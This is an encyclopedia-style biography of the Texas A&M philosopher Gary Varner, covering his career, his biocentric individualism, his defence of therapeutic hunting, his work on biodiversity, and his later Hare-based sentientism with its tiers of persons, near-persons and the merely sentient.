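# Gary Varner: Texas A&amp;M philosopher of animal and environmental ethics

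## Education and three decades at Texas A&amp;M

Gary Varner (10 March 1957 – 28 June 2023) was an American philosopher who taught at Texas A&M University from 1990 and wrote about what people owe to animals and to the rest of living nature. He also has a small place in the history of machine ethics, the field concerned with building machines that take moral considerations into account, for one early paper published in 2000. He wrote it with Jason Zinser and with Colin Allen, a departmental colleague who worked on animal minds. The paper is a minor part of his work. In the faculty profile *Gary Varner*, his Texas A&M department credits him with three books and over 50 shorter pieces, on subjects that include hunting, pet ownership, cloning and environmental law. He is not the physicist of the same name whom colleagues remember in the University of Hawaii's *In Memoriam* (2023).

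### Degrees and posts

Before a lecture at the State University of New York in Oswego in October 2011, Varner told the student newspaper that he had been curious as a child about the moral standing of animals and nature, though he would not have put it that way at the time (*Varner gives Saturday lecture*, The Oswegonian). By high school he had worked out that philosophy was the academic subject that dealt with such questions most directly, so he majored in it. Asked what he would tell himself at 21, he said he should have trained more broadly and taken a degree in psychology or animal science as well.

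His own degrees were all in philosophy. Varner (2019) set them out, with the posts that followed, in a curriculum vitae dated August of that year:

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1980 | BA, Arizona State University |
| 1983 | MA, University of Georgia |
| 1987–1988 | Lecturer, University of Wisconsin–Stevens Point |
| May 1988 | PhD, University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| Summer 1988 | Visiting assistant professor, Institute for Environmental Studies, University of Wisconsin–Madison |
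| 1988–1990 | Visiting assistant professor, Washington University in St. Louis |
| 1990 | Arrival at Texas A&M |
| 1991–1996 | Assistant professor |
| 1996–2010 | Associate professor |
| Spring 2001 | Visiting associate professor, Iowa State University |
| 2004–2010 | Director of graduate studies |
| From 2010 | Full professor |
| 2011–2014 | Head of department |

Some online biographies have Varner directing graduate studies from 1994, ten years earlier than his CV does. He was still an assistant professor in 1994, an unlikely rank for the job, so 2004 is the safer date. The ranking site AcademicInfluence, in its entry *Gary Varner*, lists three degrees from the University of California, Riverside, which appear to be an error, and then quotes a biography that puts him at Arizona State. Theodore George (2024) provides outside confirmation of Varner's headship, recording that he himself took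 over as interim head in 2014.

The date of Varner's retirement is less certain, but it was probably 2020. Only AlumniClass' *Gary Edward Varner Obituary*, on a site for former pupils of his California high school, gives that year, and it contains at least one error, giving him a year at the University of Iowa when he spent a semester at Iowa State. But other evidence fits the date. In August 2019 Varner described his post as current, and the department's profile, which calls him emeritus professor, shows him not teaching in spring 2020. Daily Nous' *Lives of Philosophers*, a column of death notices for the profession, also calls him emeritus.

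The department also describes his doctoral thesis as one of the first dissertations on environmental ethics. This is hard to check but plausible for 1988, when the journal *Environmental Ethics* was less than ten years old. His supervisor's name appears online as "Jon Morline", possibly a misspelling of Jon Moline. Varner later reworked several chapters of the thesis for his first book.

### Individual animals or whole ecosystems

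The young field that Varner joined was divided by a quarrel that is easier to follow with two terms defined. A being has an *interest* in how things go if they can go better or worse for it. A dog shut in a hot car has an interest in getting out, but the car has no interests. A being is *morally considerable* if people must count its good, for its own sake, in deciding what to do. A landowner who spares a pond because the neighbours like hearing the frogs is counting the neighbours' good. If she spares it because draining it would be bad for the frogs, she is treating the frogs as morally considerable.

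*Sentience* is the capacity for conscious experience, such as pain or pleasure. A calf that feels the branding iron is sentient, while a thermostat only reacts to heat. *Utilitarianism* is the theory that the right choice is the one that produces the most happiness, on balance, for everyone it affects, including any animals that can be happy. A utilitarian deciding whether to ban small cages for laying hens would weigh the relief to the hens against the cost to farmers and people who buy eggs.

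By the early 1980s, the well-known defenders of animals included Peter Singer, who argued on utilitarian grounds that suffering matters equally whoever suffers it, and Tom Regan, who argued that many animals have rights. Both focused on individual animals, which J. Baird Callicott thought was the wrong place for an environmentalist to start. His 1980 essay "Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair" drew on the forester Aldo Leopold, who had held that an action is right when it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the biotic community, meaning the soils, waters, plants and animals of a place taken together. On that test, the value of a particular deer depends heavily on how deer are affecting the forest. Views on which species or ecosystems matter morally in their own right are called environmental holism.

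Suppose that goats left behind by settlers on an island are eating the last stand of a rare shrub. A holist will want the goats gone, and will shoot them if nothing else works. Someone who counts only sentient individuals has trouble seeing why, because the goats can feel and the shrub can't, so the shrub's rarity can matter only through its effects on beings that feel. Holists conclude that concern for individual animals cannot support conservation. Their opponents raise an equally awkward problem for holism. If the good of the whole can justify killing goats, it is unclear what protects people, who do far more damage to ecosystems. Regan called the holist position "environmental fascism" for this reason. Callicott later softened his view, but the underlying question of what can be morally considerable stayed open.

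In "Do Species Have Standing?" (1987), Varner argued that the Endangered Species Act already gave species something close to legal rights, which leaves open whether a species has interests that morality must count. In his 1991 article "No Holism Without Pluralism", he argued against Callicott that if ecosystems are morally considerable at all, it must be for a very different reason from the one that applies to individual human beings. A holist who wants duties to both therefore needs more than one basic moral principle, a position Callicott had criticised other philosophers for accepting. Varner's CV also lists two talks from late 1991, "No Sympathy for Systems", on the moral psychology underlying Leopold's ethic, and "A Critique of Environmental Holism".

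The titles are combative, but Varner did not want to drive animal advocates and environmentalists further apart. In May 1993 he presented "Can Animal Rights Activists Be Environmentalists?" at an invitation-only conference in Florida, where Callicott was among the ten other participants. Editors of three anthologies later reprinted the paper. Varner thought environmental philosophers had too quickly assumed the answer was no. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their work, Varner attacks "two dogmas of environmental ethics" in his 1998 book: that animal rights philosophies are at odds with sound environmental policy, and that human-centred views are too.

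That book established his reputation in the field. Gary Comstock's *Review of Gary Varner, Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition* (2013) said it had shown him to be "one of our most original and trenchant of environmental ethicists". Comstock was well disposed toward Varner, having edited a textbook to which Varner contributed a chapter, but he knew the work well.

### Work with people outside philosophy

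In a 1994 article in the *Hastings Center Report*, Varner argued that people who experiment on animals and those who campaign for them have more in common than most people think. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, a better understanding of the arguments could replace "the current politics of confrontation" with a real conversation.

In the 1993–94 academic year, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Gulf of Mexico Project gave Varner, Tarla Rai Peterson and Susan Gilbertz $59,734 for "Addressing Coastal Challenges Through Environmental Ethics Education". The three ran environmental ethics workshops for representatives of interest groups involved in environmental controversies on the Texas coast, and assessed the workshops' effect on them. They presented the research at a conflict-management conference in Oregon in June 1994. Two publications followed: a 1996 chapter, "Teaching Environmental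 Ethics as a Method of Conflict Management", and a 2001 article, with two further co-authors, on health-care providers and practical environmentalism in Cameron County, on the Mexican border.

The idea behind the chapter's title is attractive. People who can name the principle they are relying on may find that an opponent relies on it too, or at least that they disagree less than they thought. In his CV, Varner gives the aim and budget of the Texas coast project but no findings, so the entry is good evidence of what he tried but not of whether it worked.

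In the 1990s Varner often spoke to audiences with a practical stake in animal and environmental ethics. He lectured to judges in Nevada and Wisconsin on the philosophical views behind the two sides of environmental lawsuits. In February 1993 he gave a keynote on professional ethics to about 1,000 members of the Society for Range Management, whose field is the care of grazing land. In 1994 he spoke at the Texas State Capitol about when a rule limiting the use of land counts as a government taking of property that requires compensation. From 1996 to 2005 he taught at five-day institutes for life scientists who wanted to add some ethics to their courses. Although he had given a talk in 1991 called "Why Dairy Products Are Immoral", the American Alfalfa Processors Association, whose members process a crop that feeds dairy cattle, invited him to San Antonio in 2000 to talk about property, land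 and animals.

Varner also learned from others at Texas A&M through BLAB (Brains, Learning and Animal Behavior), a working group that met every two weeks to discuss readings in cognitive ethology, the study of animals' mental lives through their behaviour. It drew faculty and graduate students from several colleges of the university and brought in one or two outside speakers a year. The university's humanities centre had given it $1,500 a year since 2004–05. Varner told The Oswegonian he wished he had had training in psychology, and the group partly made up for that. It continued to meet while he was writing his 2012 book on animal cognition and ethics.

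Varner's largest shared grant was a $433,697 Department of Agriculture award to develop college teaching materials on the ethics of using animals. He was one of six co-investigators. The award began in 2010 and, after a freeze and a renewal, ran until summer 2017.

*Scientific, Ethical, and Economic Aspects of Farm Animal Welfare* (2018) appeared less than a year later. Its publisher, the Council for Agricultural Science and Technology (CAST), is a nonprofit whose members include scientific societies, farm groups and companies such as Tyson Foods. To update its 1997 report on the subject, CAST appointed a task force of 15, most of them animal scientists, veterinarians and economists. Varner and Raymond Anthony of the University of Alaska Anchorage were the members from philosophy departments. CAST sent the new report to members of Congress, the White House and several federal agencies. According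 to Purdue University, co-chair Candace Croney also briefed House and Senate staff and the American Farm Bureau.

The report is partly an argument for involving philosophers in debates about farm animals. People in agriculture often answer public concern about these animals by insisting that policy be based on science. The task force replied that science can measure the risks a practice poses to an animal's welfare but cannot settle what level of risk is acceptable, which is a question of values. The members then explained the main ethical positions for readers unfamiliar with them. They linked talk of "animal welfare" to arguments from consequences, such as the claim that the benefits of animal research outweigh the harm to the animals. They linked talk of "animal rights" to the view that there are limits to what anyone may do to a sentient individual without its consent, even when the results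 would be very good on balance. They also described the idea of a tacit bargain in which people owe animals good care in return for what the animals provide.

It is impossible to tell how much of this is Varner's work. In its foreword, CAST credits the whole task force with drafting and revising the text, and the section on ethics reads as a fair consensus document with few signs of his own views. It does not mention R. M. Hare's version of utilitarianism, which had been Varner's main subject for over a decade. It also uses "biocentric" for the view that species have value in themselves, whereas Varner had spent much of the 1990s defending a biocentrism about individual organisms.

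In the same year, Varner published an overview of engineering approaches to improving farm animal welfare with Croney, two other members of the task force and a fourth co-author. It appeared in the *Journal of Agricultural and Environmental Ethics*. He and Clare Palmer, a colleague at Texas A&M, also edited a special issue of the journal on animals and engineering that year.

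## Do all living things have interests? The books of 1998 and 2017

*In Nature's Interests?* (Varner 1998) takes a position between the animal advocates and the holists. Varner agreed with Singer and Regan that only individuals count morally, but he argued that every living thing, including those that cannot feel, has interests that people must take into account. Even a dandelion has such interests, although they count for very little. He called this view biocentric individualism. Under this view, a forest has no claim of its own, apart from the claims of the trees, birds and fungi living in it.

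Others had defended parts of this view before him. Kenneth Goodpaster argued in 1978 that being alive is enough to make something morally considerable, and Paul Taylor, in *Respect for Nature* (1986), added that all organisms have equal worth. This made it hard for Taylor to explain why people may kill plants to eat. Varner agreed that plants are morally considerable but rejected the claim that all organisms have equal worth.

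### Desires, and needs that nobody desires

Varner argues against holism early in the book, with Callicott as his main example. He puts the burden of proof on holists, who need to show either that ecosystems have interests or that they are valuable for some other reason. Almost everyone accepts that people have interests, and most would say the same of dogs. It is harder to show that a lake has them. When silt slowly turns a lake into a marsh, the trout lose and the reeds gain, but it is not obvious that anything bad has happened to the lake. This gives Varner a reason to see how far he can get with individuals alone, though it doesn't refute holism.

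Varner begins with desires, the least controversial source of interests. A dog in a hot car wants to get out, and getting out is good for it. It is less clear which animals have desires. A young sunflower follows the sun without wanting light, so moving toward a goal is not enough to show desire. Varner thought desire also requires some practical reasoning, meaning that an animal's beliefs about how to get what it wants partly explain how it pursues it.

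Learning experiments offer some evidence. In a reversal test, an experimenter rewards an animal for choosing one of two colours, then switches the reward to the other colour, and keeps switching. Rats and pigeons adjust faster with practice, which suggests they have learned something about the pattern. In early studies, fish did not. From evidence of this kind, Varner concluded that mammals and birds have desires and that fish probably do not. The cut-off was always shaky, because an animal can fail a test that simply doesn't suit it, and researchers have since found more flexible learning in some fish. Varner kept returning to these animals: his CV lists a two-page article on their moral status from 1993 and a 2011 review of Victoria Braithwaite's *Do Fish Feel Pain?*

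Varner argues that oysters and oaks have interests even though they have no desires. His argument starts with people. Nineteenth-century sailors needed ascorbic acid, or vitamin C, to avoid scurvy, a disease that makes gums bleed and old wounds reopen. Getting ascorbic acid was in their interest, even though they could not have desired it because nobody knew it existed until the twentieth century.

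An obvious reply is that the sailors wanted to stay healthy and would have wanted ascorbic acid if they had known what it did. Many philosophers therefore say that a person's interests depend on what she would want if she were well informed and gave fair weight to every stage of her life. This view fits the sailors' case fairly well, but it is harder to apply to animals. Varner used the example of a house cat that wants to go outside, where it may catch a fatal virus. Staying in may be better for the cat, but it is hard to say what the cat would want if it understood viruses, because an animal that understood them would be so unlike a cat.

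Varner's solution was that sailors and cats also have *biological interests*, which do not depend on what they want or would want. He had developed the idea in "Biological Functions and Biological Interests" (1990), an article that two anthologies later reprinted. An organism has a biological interest in whatever its organs and other parts have the function of doing. Doing something is the function of a part if two conditions hold:

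- the organism does it as a result of having the part, and
- the organism has the part because doing this helped its ancestors survive and reproduce.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because the pumping helped their ancestors and the noise didn't, so an animal has a biological interest in its blood circulating but not in the thumping. An oak has roots because taking up water helped earlier oaks, so it has a biological interest in taking up water. A sailor's gums have the function of holding his teeth in place, which they can't do for long without vitamin C.

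This definition was also meant to exclude machines. The philosopher R. G. Frey had objected that if having needs is enough for having interests, a tractor has an interest in being oiled. Varner could answer that a tractor has its parts because they suit the purposes of designers and farmers, so the oil is good for the farmer. Ecosystems fail the test for a similar reason. Natural selection shaped the oak's roots and the beaver's teeth, but a forest's streams and soils are not there because they helped ancestral forests reproduce.

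It is less clear why an organism's history should matter so much. A bacterium assembled from scratch in a laboratory would have no ancestors, so on Varner's definition it would have no interests, even if it were identical to a wild one and needed the same things to stay alive. A history of selection also doesn't sharply separate organisms from machines, since manufacturers keep a part from one tractor model to the next because it worked, which is a kind of selection. John Basl and Ronald Sandler later argued that if a history of selection gives a plant a good of its own, it is hard to deny that an artefact has one too.

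### From biological interests to moral standing

The philosopher Mark Rowlands reconstructs the book's central argument in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Fish and simpler organisms have no desires.
2. All living things nevertheless have biological needs, and it is plausible to count these as interests.
3. How well an organism's life goes depends at least partly on its interests, and not only on its desires.
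4. So all living things have a welfare.
5. So all living things are morally considerable.

Rowlands's objection concerns the link between interests and welfare. The link is easy to see with desires, because getting what one wants usually makes life go better. Varner can't take it for granted once he also counts the functions of body parts as interests. A woman who doesn't want children might take the contraceptive pill. Her ovaries have the function of releasing eggs, so on Varner's definition she has a biological interest in ovulating, which the pill frustrates. Yet it would be odd to say that this makes her worse off in even a small way. Varner could reply that her desires easily outweigh this interest, but that still assumes that frustrating it is in some way bad for her.

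Jon Jensen, who reviewed the book for *Ethics and the Environment*, thought that Varner had not done enough to show that biological interests matter morally in themselves. Someone can agree that drought is bad for an oak, in the sense that it keeps the roots from performing their function, and still ask why anyone should care for the oak's sake. Jensen's objection is harder to answer than Rowlands's because it would still apply even if Varner's account of plant welfare were perfect.

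Varner's best answer is the example of the sailors. If their need for vitamin C mattered morally, and for some reason other than a desire for the vitamin, then a need can matter without a desire behind it. It would then be arbitrary to count such needs in sailors and ignore them in oaks. But the sailors also suffered from scurvy and wanted to live, which may be the whole reason their need mattered. A fairer comparison with the oak would be a patient who has permanently lost consciousness and whose family and doctors will never learn what happens to her. If she develops scurvy, is that bad for her in a way that anyone should care about? People who say yes have some reason to agree with Varner about the oak. The example of the sailors gives no such reason to people who say no, and they have little other reason to agree with him.

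Varner restated his position in a 2002 chapter, "Biocentric Individualism", which editors reprinted four times over the next eleven years. As a result, the position still appeared in textbooks after he had abandoned it for sentientism, the view that all and only sentient beings are morally considerable.

### Ranking the interests

If every organism counts morally, a theory has to explain why people may kill plants for food. Varner ranked biological interests lowest, the satisfaction of desires above them, and the satisfaction of *ground projects* highest. He took that term from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A ground project is a cluster of someone's most important desires, which give her a reason to go on living, such as raising her children or finishing a history of her town. Varner thought that only humans have ground projects.

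The ranking rests on an idea from the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, that satisfying a more inclusive interest creates more value. Raising a child includes thousands of smaller aims, such as getting her to school and teaching her to swim, and it gives them their point. A wish for a biscuit includes almost nothing else. Varner drew two priority principles from this:

- Generally speaking, the death of a being that has desires is worse than the death of a being that has none.
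- Generally speaking, satisfying a ground project matters more than satisfying desires that do not give someone a reason to go on living.

The publisher of Varner's 2002 paperback describes the priority for beings with desires as "sentientist" and the priority for ground projects as "anthropocentric", but a plant's interests still count under both principles.

Suppose a surgeon can save a woman by replacing her failing heart valve with one from a pig. The pig has desires, so its death is worse than the death of the plants it would have eaten. But the woman has children to raise, a kind of project the pig lacks, so saving her takes priority under Varner's ranking. Now suppose she only wants bacon. That desire is not part of what makes her life worth living, so it has no such priority, and killing the pig prevents the satisfaction of all its future desires.

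People can build a ground project out of almost anything. A rancher may have organised his whole life around raising cattle where his father did. If that makes his ranching a ground project, the ranking seems to protect much of what animal advocates want to stop. Varner could say that the rancher might find another project, but people do not easily change what they live for. The words "generally speaking" leave room for judgement in such cases but give little guidance on how to use it.

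The ranking favours humans, and Varner accepted the word "anthropocentric" for it. He gave priority to some interests that only humans have, but he denied that only humans have value in themselves. He also thought that such a ranking was good for the environment, contrary to one of the "two dogmas" he attacked in the book. Ground projects take decades and require clean water, fertile soil and a tolerable climate. Future people will have ground projects too. Someone who puts these projects first therefore has strong reasons to protect the systems they depend on, and can vote to save a wetland without first deciding whether it has value in itself.

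This argument is convincing for wetlands that filter a city's water but much weaker for a rare snail that nobody uses or has heard of. Varner took up that problem nearly twenty years later in *Defending Biodiversity*.

### When an animal advocate can support hunting

Hunting was Varner's main test case for reconciling animal rights with environmentalism. He discussed it in his 1993 Florida paper, which he reworked for the book. Environmentalists often support hunting and animal advocates usually oppose it, but Varner thought both sides were lumping together several activities with different aims.

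Varner defined *therapeutic hunting* as hunting that aims to secure the overall welfare of the hunted species, the integrity of its ecosystem, or both. Subsistence hunting, by contrast, aims to get food, and sport hunting aims to get trophies, provide recreation or keep up a tradition. To identify which animals need hunting, he used the term *obligatory management species* for those that fairly regularly outgrow what their range can support, harming their own future generations and other species. Deer and elk are the usual examples. Mourning doves and grey squirrels do not normally do this, so hunting them is hard to justify as therapeutic.

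Imagine a valley that can feed 200 deer through the winter. The wolves are long gone, and 320 deer are alive in autumn. If nobody intervenes, the herd strips the shrubs and young trees, and 190 deer starve by spring. The damaged valley can then feed only 150. If hunters shoot 120 deer in autumn instead, most of the remaining 200 survive and the plants recover.

A utilitarian such as Singer would judge the hunt largely by how much suffering it causes or prevents. A well-placed bullet kills a deer faster than starvation, which takes weeks, and the hunt leads to 70 fewer deaths, although the suffering of deer that escape wounded counts against it. If contraception could keep the herd at 200 with less suffering, a utilitarian should prefer it. But where contraception would not work or would cost too much, someone who cares only about the welfare of individual deer can favor the hunt.

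Regan's view is harder to reconcile with therapeutic hunting, because he held that animals have rights that people may not override merely to produce a better overall outcome. He accepted an exception for cases where some innocent individuals will be harmed whatever anyone does. If the harms are comparable, he thought, one should override the rights of the few rather than the many. Varner argued that by this rule Regan should accept therapeutic hunting. Regan did not accept it, and thought wildlife managers should keep human predators away and otherwise leave wild animals alone.

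Regan has a good answer. A deer that starves suffers a terrible harm, but nobody violates its rights, whereas a hunter violates the rights of the deer he shoots. Regan's rule is for people who must choose whose rights to override, and the manager of the valley can choose to override none. Some of the 120 deer would also have survived the winter without the hunt. So Varner's case works well for utilitarian animal advocates and less well for defenders of rights.

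It also leaves out most hunting as people now practise it. Hunters who want antlers shoot bucks, but the size of next year's herd depends more on how many does are left, so a therapeutic hunt would often have to target does.

In 2001, the philosopher Jennifer Everett listed Varner's paper among several that had considerably narrowed the rift between animal advocates and environmental ethicists. She then discussed a remaining tension over predation. Critics had argued that anyone who objects to hunting should also want to protect rabbits from foxes, and so can't value nature as it is. Everett denied that animal advocates are committed to this. Jensen found Varner's attempt at reconciliation too narrow, though he thought biocentric individualism had promise as a way of bringing the two sides together.

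The island goats from the holism dispute show the limits of this agreement. If the goats regularly overgraze and starve, an animal advocate has the same reason to cull them as to cull the deer. But if the goats are healthy and their numbers are stable, shooting them would not benefit them, even if they are eating the last of a rare shrub. A biocentric individualist can count the shrubs' interests, but Varner's principles rank the death of a goat as worse than the death of a shrub, and rarity gives a shrub no extra interests.

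Varner kept writing about hunting for most of his career. He wrote an encyclopedia entry on culling in 2009 and a long chapter on hunting and environmental ethics for an Oxford handbook in 2011, and he and Raymond Anthony later wrote an entry on subsistence hunting. The World Biodiversity Forum in Davos invited him to give a keynote in February 2020 on compassionate conservation, a movement whose supporters generally oppose killing individual animals for the sake of a species.

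### Is there a good argument for saving every species?

Varner wrote *Defending Biodiversity* (2017) with the ecologist Jonathan Newman and the philosopher Stefan Linquist, both of the University of Guelph in Canada. They examined the usual arguments for conservation and asked whether these, even when sound, justify protecting biodiversity in general, including species that are neither useful nor popular.

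Many arguments from usefulness support a good deal of conservation but leave a large number of species without protection. Ecosystems with more species often produce more plant growth, but the benefit tends to level off as species are added, so losing a rare one may make little difference. Wild plants have given medicine some important drugs, but any particular unstudied plant is unlikely to supply the next one. Tourists will pay to see elephants and coral reefs, but few of them travel to see beetles.

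Appeals to the value of nature in itself face different problems. Concern for sentient animals covers the last rhinoceros, but gives her no more weight than a rhinoceros of a common species with the same capacities. Biocentric individualism, Varner's own earlier view, likewise gives a rare orchid the same weight as a dandelion, and for the same reason. Holism would protect species directly, but the three authors did not find the arguments for it convincing. They saw more promise in the argument that people have reason to preserve wild species for their aesthetic value, much as they have reason to preserve great paintings. That argument also needs work, since it has to cover organisms that most people find dull or ugly.

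Roberta Millstein, Jay Odenbaugh and Jennifer Welchman criticised the book at a two-hour session in Vancouver in April 2019, with all three authors there to respond. *Biology & Philosophy* published a collection of articles on the book the next year. Millstein defended Aldo Leopold's case for conservation. She argued that the authors had relied on Callicott's interpretation of Leopold, which rests mainly on moral sentiments such as sympathy. She reads Leopold as basing his case on the way people, other organisms, soils and waters depend on one another and so form a community.

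If Millstein is right about Leopold, the book's criticisms of Callicott do not settle whether Leopold's own view can support conservation. A defender of that view still has to explain how dependence creates a duty. People who depend on a river have a good reason to look after it, but this is again an argument from usefulness, and it gives them little reason to protect a species on which little depends.

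## Persons, near-persons and the merely sentient: the book of 2012

In 2001 Varner taught a graduate class on Peter Singer. The students began with *Moral Thinking* (1981) by R. M. Hare, the Oxford philosopher who had taught Singer, and Varner kept asking them how far Hare's theory supported Singer's conclusions about animals. Hare had never worked this out systematically. Varner's 2012 book grew out of the class, which he recalled in an overview for a 2018 panel on the book. Michael Schefczyk and Christoph Schmidt-Petri (2021) published the overview in *Utility, Progress, and Technology*.

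Varner first proposed a single book, *Harey Animals*, to Oxford University Press, then split it into a theoretical volume and a practical one. According to his CV, the National Science Foundation gave him $54,699 for the book in 2006–07, when its working title was *Persons, Near-Persons, and the Merely Sentient*. The theoretical volume appeared in 2012 as *Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition*.

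In his 2012 book, Varner gave up his earlier view that all living things count morally and adopted sentientism. He explained the change only briefly. Rebekah Humphreys and Robin Attfield, who hold the kind of view he abandoned, noted in their 2013 *Review of Gary E. Varner, Personhood, Ethics and Animal Cognition* that he said Hare had largely convinced him. On Hare's theory, morality weighs the preferences of everyone affected, and an oak has none. But in 1998 Varner had argued that a need can matter without a desire behind it, and Hare's theory assumes the opposite without refuting that argument. Humphreys and Attfield similarly objected that it is unclear whether interests depend on preferences, or whether people may disregard creatures that have none.

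### Living by rules, and choosing them

Hare tried to derive utilitarianism from the logic of moral language. He thought that anyone who makes a moral judgement must be willing to judge similar cases alike, must let the judgement override other considerations, and must act on it, other things being equal. In his example, a driver badly needs a parking space but can use it only by moving a bicycle, which its owner would slightly prefer her to leave alone. Hare thought that if the driver has to accept the same judgement whichever of the two she turns out to be, she will weigh the owner's preference as if it were her own, and will move the bicycle. Weighing the preferences of everyone affected by a choice in this way amounts to utilitarianism.

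In his 2012 review of *Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition*, Brian Berkey identifies the argument's weak step, since other principles can pass the same test. The driver could hold that nobody should move other people's property without asking, and accept that rule whether as driver or as owner. People also often sincerely believe they ought to do something and then fail to do it, which should be impossible if accepting a judgement means acting on it. Varner acknowledged this problem, but suggested that moral language with Hare's three features would have helped early humans survive. Humphreys and Attfield replied that humans have flourished despite constantly failing to live up to their principles.

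Utilitarianism doesn't need Hare's proof to be plausible, however, and the rest of the book depends more on his *two-level* version of the theory. At the critical level, people work out which choice would produce the most happiness. Most of the time, they should think at the intuitive level instead, following fairly simple rules without calculating. Critical thinking is for choosing and revising those rules, and for cases where they conflict or don't apply.

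The rules are useful to, for example, a man who has drunk three beers at a friend's house. The roads are empty, home is ten minutes away, and a taxi costs $40. If he estimates the expected harm himself, he will probably decide to drive, because he wants his own bed and the beer makes him overrate his driving. Someone who never drives after drinking will waste some taxi fares over a lifetime, but is much less likely to kill anyone.

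Varner distinguished four kinds of intuitive-level rules:

- *common morality*, which a society teaches nearly everyone, such as keeping promises
- *personal morality*, which varies with temperament, so that a man who can't stop at one beer may do best never to drink
- *professional ethics*, such as a doctor's duty to keep patients' secrets
- *law*.

This gave him an answer to a standard objection, that utilitarianism requires a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five. Varner accepted that the surgeon should do so in an imaginary case where all the consequences are stipulated. Real surgeons never know all the consequences, so the best rule for them forbids it outright. Berkey thought this kind of reply worked well against many objections.

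### Which animals can feel pain?

To decide which animals the rules must cover, Varner compared them with humans, who certainly feel pain. Kristin Andrews's 2014 review of the book lists the four similarities he looked for:

- The animal has nociceptors, nerve endings that detect damage, and they connect to its brain.
- Its body releases natural opioids.
- It responds to painkillers.
- It behaves as if it were in pain, for instance by guarding a wound.

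Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid, meet these criteria. Varner concluded that probably all vertebrates can feel pain and that invertebrates other than cephalopods cannot. He thought new evidence might change this conclusion, but that legislators had to act on the evidence they had.

He found further support in learning experiments. In one kind, a researcher plays a tone and, after a very short gap, blows a puff of air at the subject's eye, until the subject learns to blink at the tone. People who learn this report being conscious as they do so. Rabbits learn it too, which Varner took as evidence that they are conscious. Andrews objected that people often invent explanations of how they solved a problem, so their reports are a poor guide to what learning requires. She also questioned his choice of theory, on which a mental state is conscious only if the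 creature has a thought about it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers had used that theory to argue that animals are not conscious at all.

The new boundary included fish, which Varner had thought in 1998 probably had no desires. The two positions are hard to reconcile because, as he pointed out at the 2018 panel, doctors define pain partly as something the sufferer wants to end, so a fish in pain has at least one desire.

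Research since 2012 has weakened Varner's case for excluding other invertebrates. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, led a 2021 review for the British government that recommended treating crabs, lobsters and their relatives as sentient, along with cephalopods. Parliament included both groups in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. That year, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between feeders heated to 55°C and unheated ones. The bees avoided the heated feeders when all the sugar water was equally sweet, but used them more often when they held the sweeter solution. This looks more like weighing heat against sweetness than like a reflex.

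The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), a statement by scientists and philosophers, reports "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including crustaceans and insects. This is a weaker claim than Varner made for fish, but a stronger one than he accepted for insects.

### Memory, planning and stolen food

All sentient animals count on Varner's view, but he thought their lives differ in moral significance. He sorted them into three groups:

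| Group | Distinguishing capacity | Varner's examples in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | A sense of their own life as a story | Typical humans, perhaps only from adolescence |
| Near-persons | A robust, conscious sense of their own past and future, but no life story | Great apes, whales and dolphins, elephants, crows and jays; less certainly parrots, monkeys and rats |
| The merely sentient | Conscious experience of the present | Perhaps fish; probably farm animals, on the evidence then available |

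Someone can know that she was born in Leeds without remembering it, but she can relive her wedding. The psychologist Endel Tulving used the term *autonoetic consciousness* for the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future in this way. Animals can't report whether they do this, so the evidence about them is indirect.

Some of the evidence comes from mirror tests. In 1970, Gordon Gallup put dye on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees, and when they woke and saw a mirror, they touched the marks. Varner took research of this kind as good evidence for chimpanzees and as strongly suggestive for bonobos, elephants and dolphins. Masanori Kohda and colleagues (2019) later reported that the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, scrapes its throat after seeing a mark there in a mirror. Either some fish belong in the same category as the apes, or the mirror test is weaker evidence than Varner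 thought.

Scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it, provided evidence of planning. Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) kept jays in two compartments on alternate mornings, one where they got breakfast and one where they didn't. When the jays were unexpectedly able to store nuts in the evening, they stored more in the compartment without breakfast.

Varner relied heavily on another jay experiment, by Nathan Emery and Nicky Clayton. They let jays hide food while another jay watched, and later gave them a chance to move it in private. Jays that had stolen food from others tended to move theirs, while jays that had never stolen tended to leave it. Varner thought this was hard to explain unless the former thieves understood what the watching bird might do. Andrews suggested that a thief may instead have learned that food tends to vanish when another bird has been present, and applied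 this to its own food without thinking about any other bird's mind. She also complained that Varner's case for mind-reading in elephants and dolphins rested on anecdotes and very small samples.

Varner distinguished persons from near-persons by language, because he thought that a life story requires it. Comstock doubted this, noting that the animal scientist Temple Grandin says she thinks in pictures. If a human can understand her own life story that way, perhaps some animals can too. Andrews thought Varner had dismissed apes too quickly by looking at their calls and neglecting the research on their gestures.

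### Does a life story make a life matter more?

Varner thought that persons have more at stake over their whole lives, for better and for worse, than merely sentient animals do. A woman can look forward to a holiday, enjoy it and remember it for years, whereas a merely sentient animal would have only the holiday. She can also dread an operation for weeks. But Varner did not think that a person's toothache matters more than an equally bad one in a dog.

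A panel tested this claim on 24 July 2018 at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *15th Conference of the International Society for Utilitarian Studies*. Adam Shriver argued that memory and anticipation use up attention, so he enjoys a good meal less if he thinks about a day at the beach while eating it. Varner replied that Shriver might well be right, and that psychologists and neuroscientists would have to settle it. Alastair Norcross suggested that creatures living in the present may have pleasures that people can't imagine, because people are always looking backward and forward. Varner said his own experience was different, since he could still lose himself in simpler pleasures. But Norcross was talking about minds quite unlike Varner's, and introspection provides little evidence about those.

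Shriver also denied that persons can have worse lives than animals, even if they can have better ones. He imagined people with great ambitions who usually fail but never feel bad about it. Their lives would fall short of what they might have been, but would still be worth living. This matters for medical research because causing pain or depression in animals in the hope of treating humans is easier to defend if humans can have much worse lives than animals. Varner answered that someone whose life has gone badly also suffers a disappointment no animal can feel. That is true, but it doesn't show that the person is worse off overall, because Shriver's point about attention applies to misery as well.

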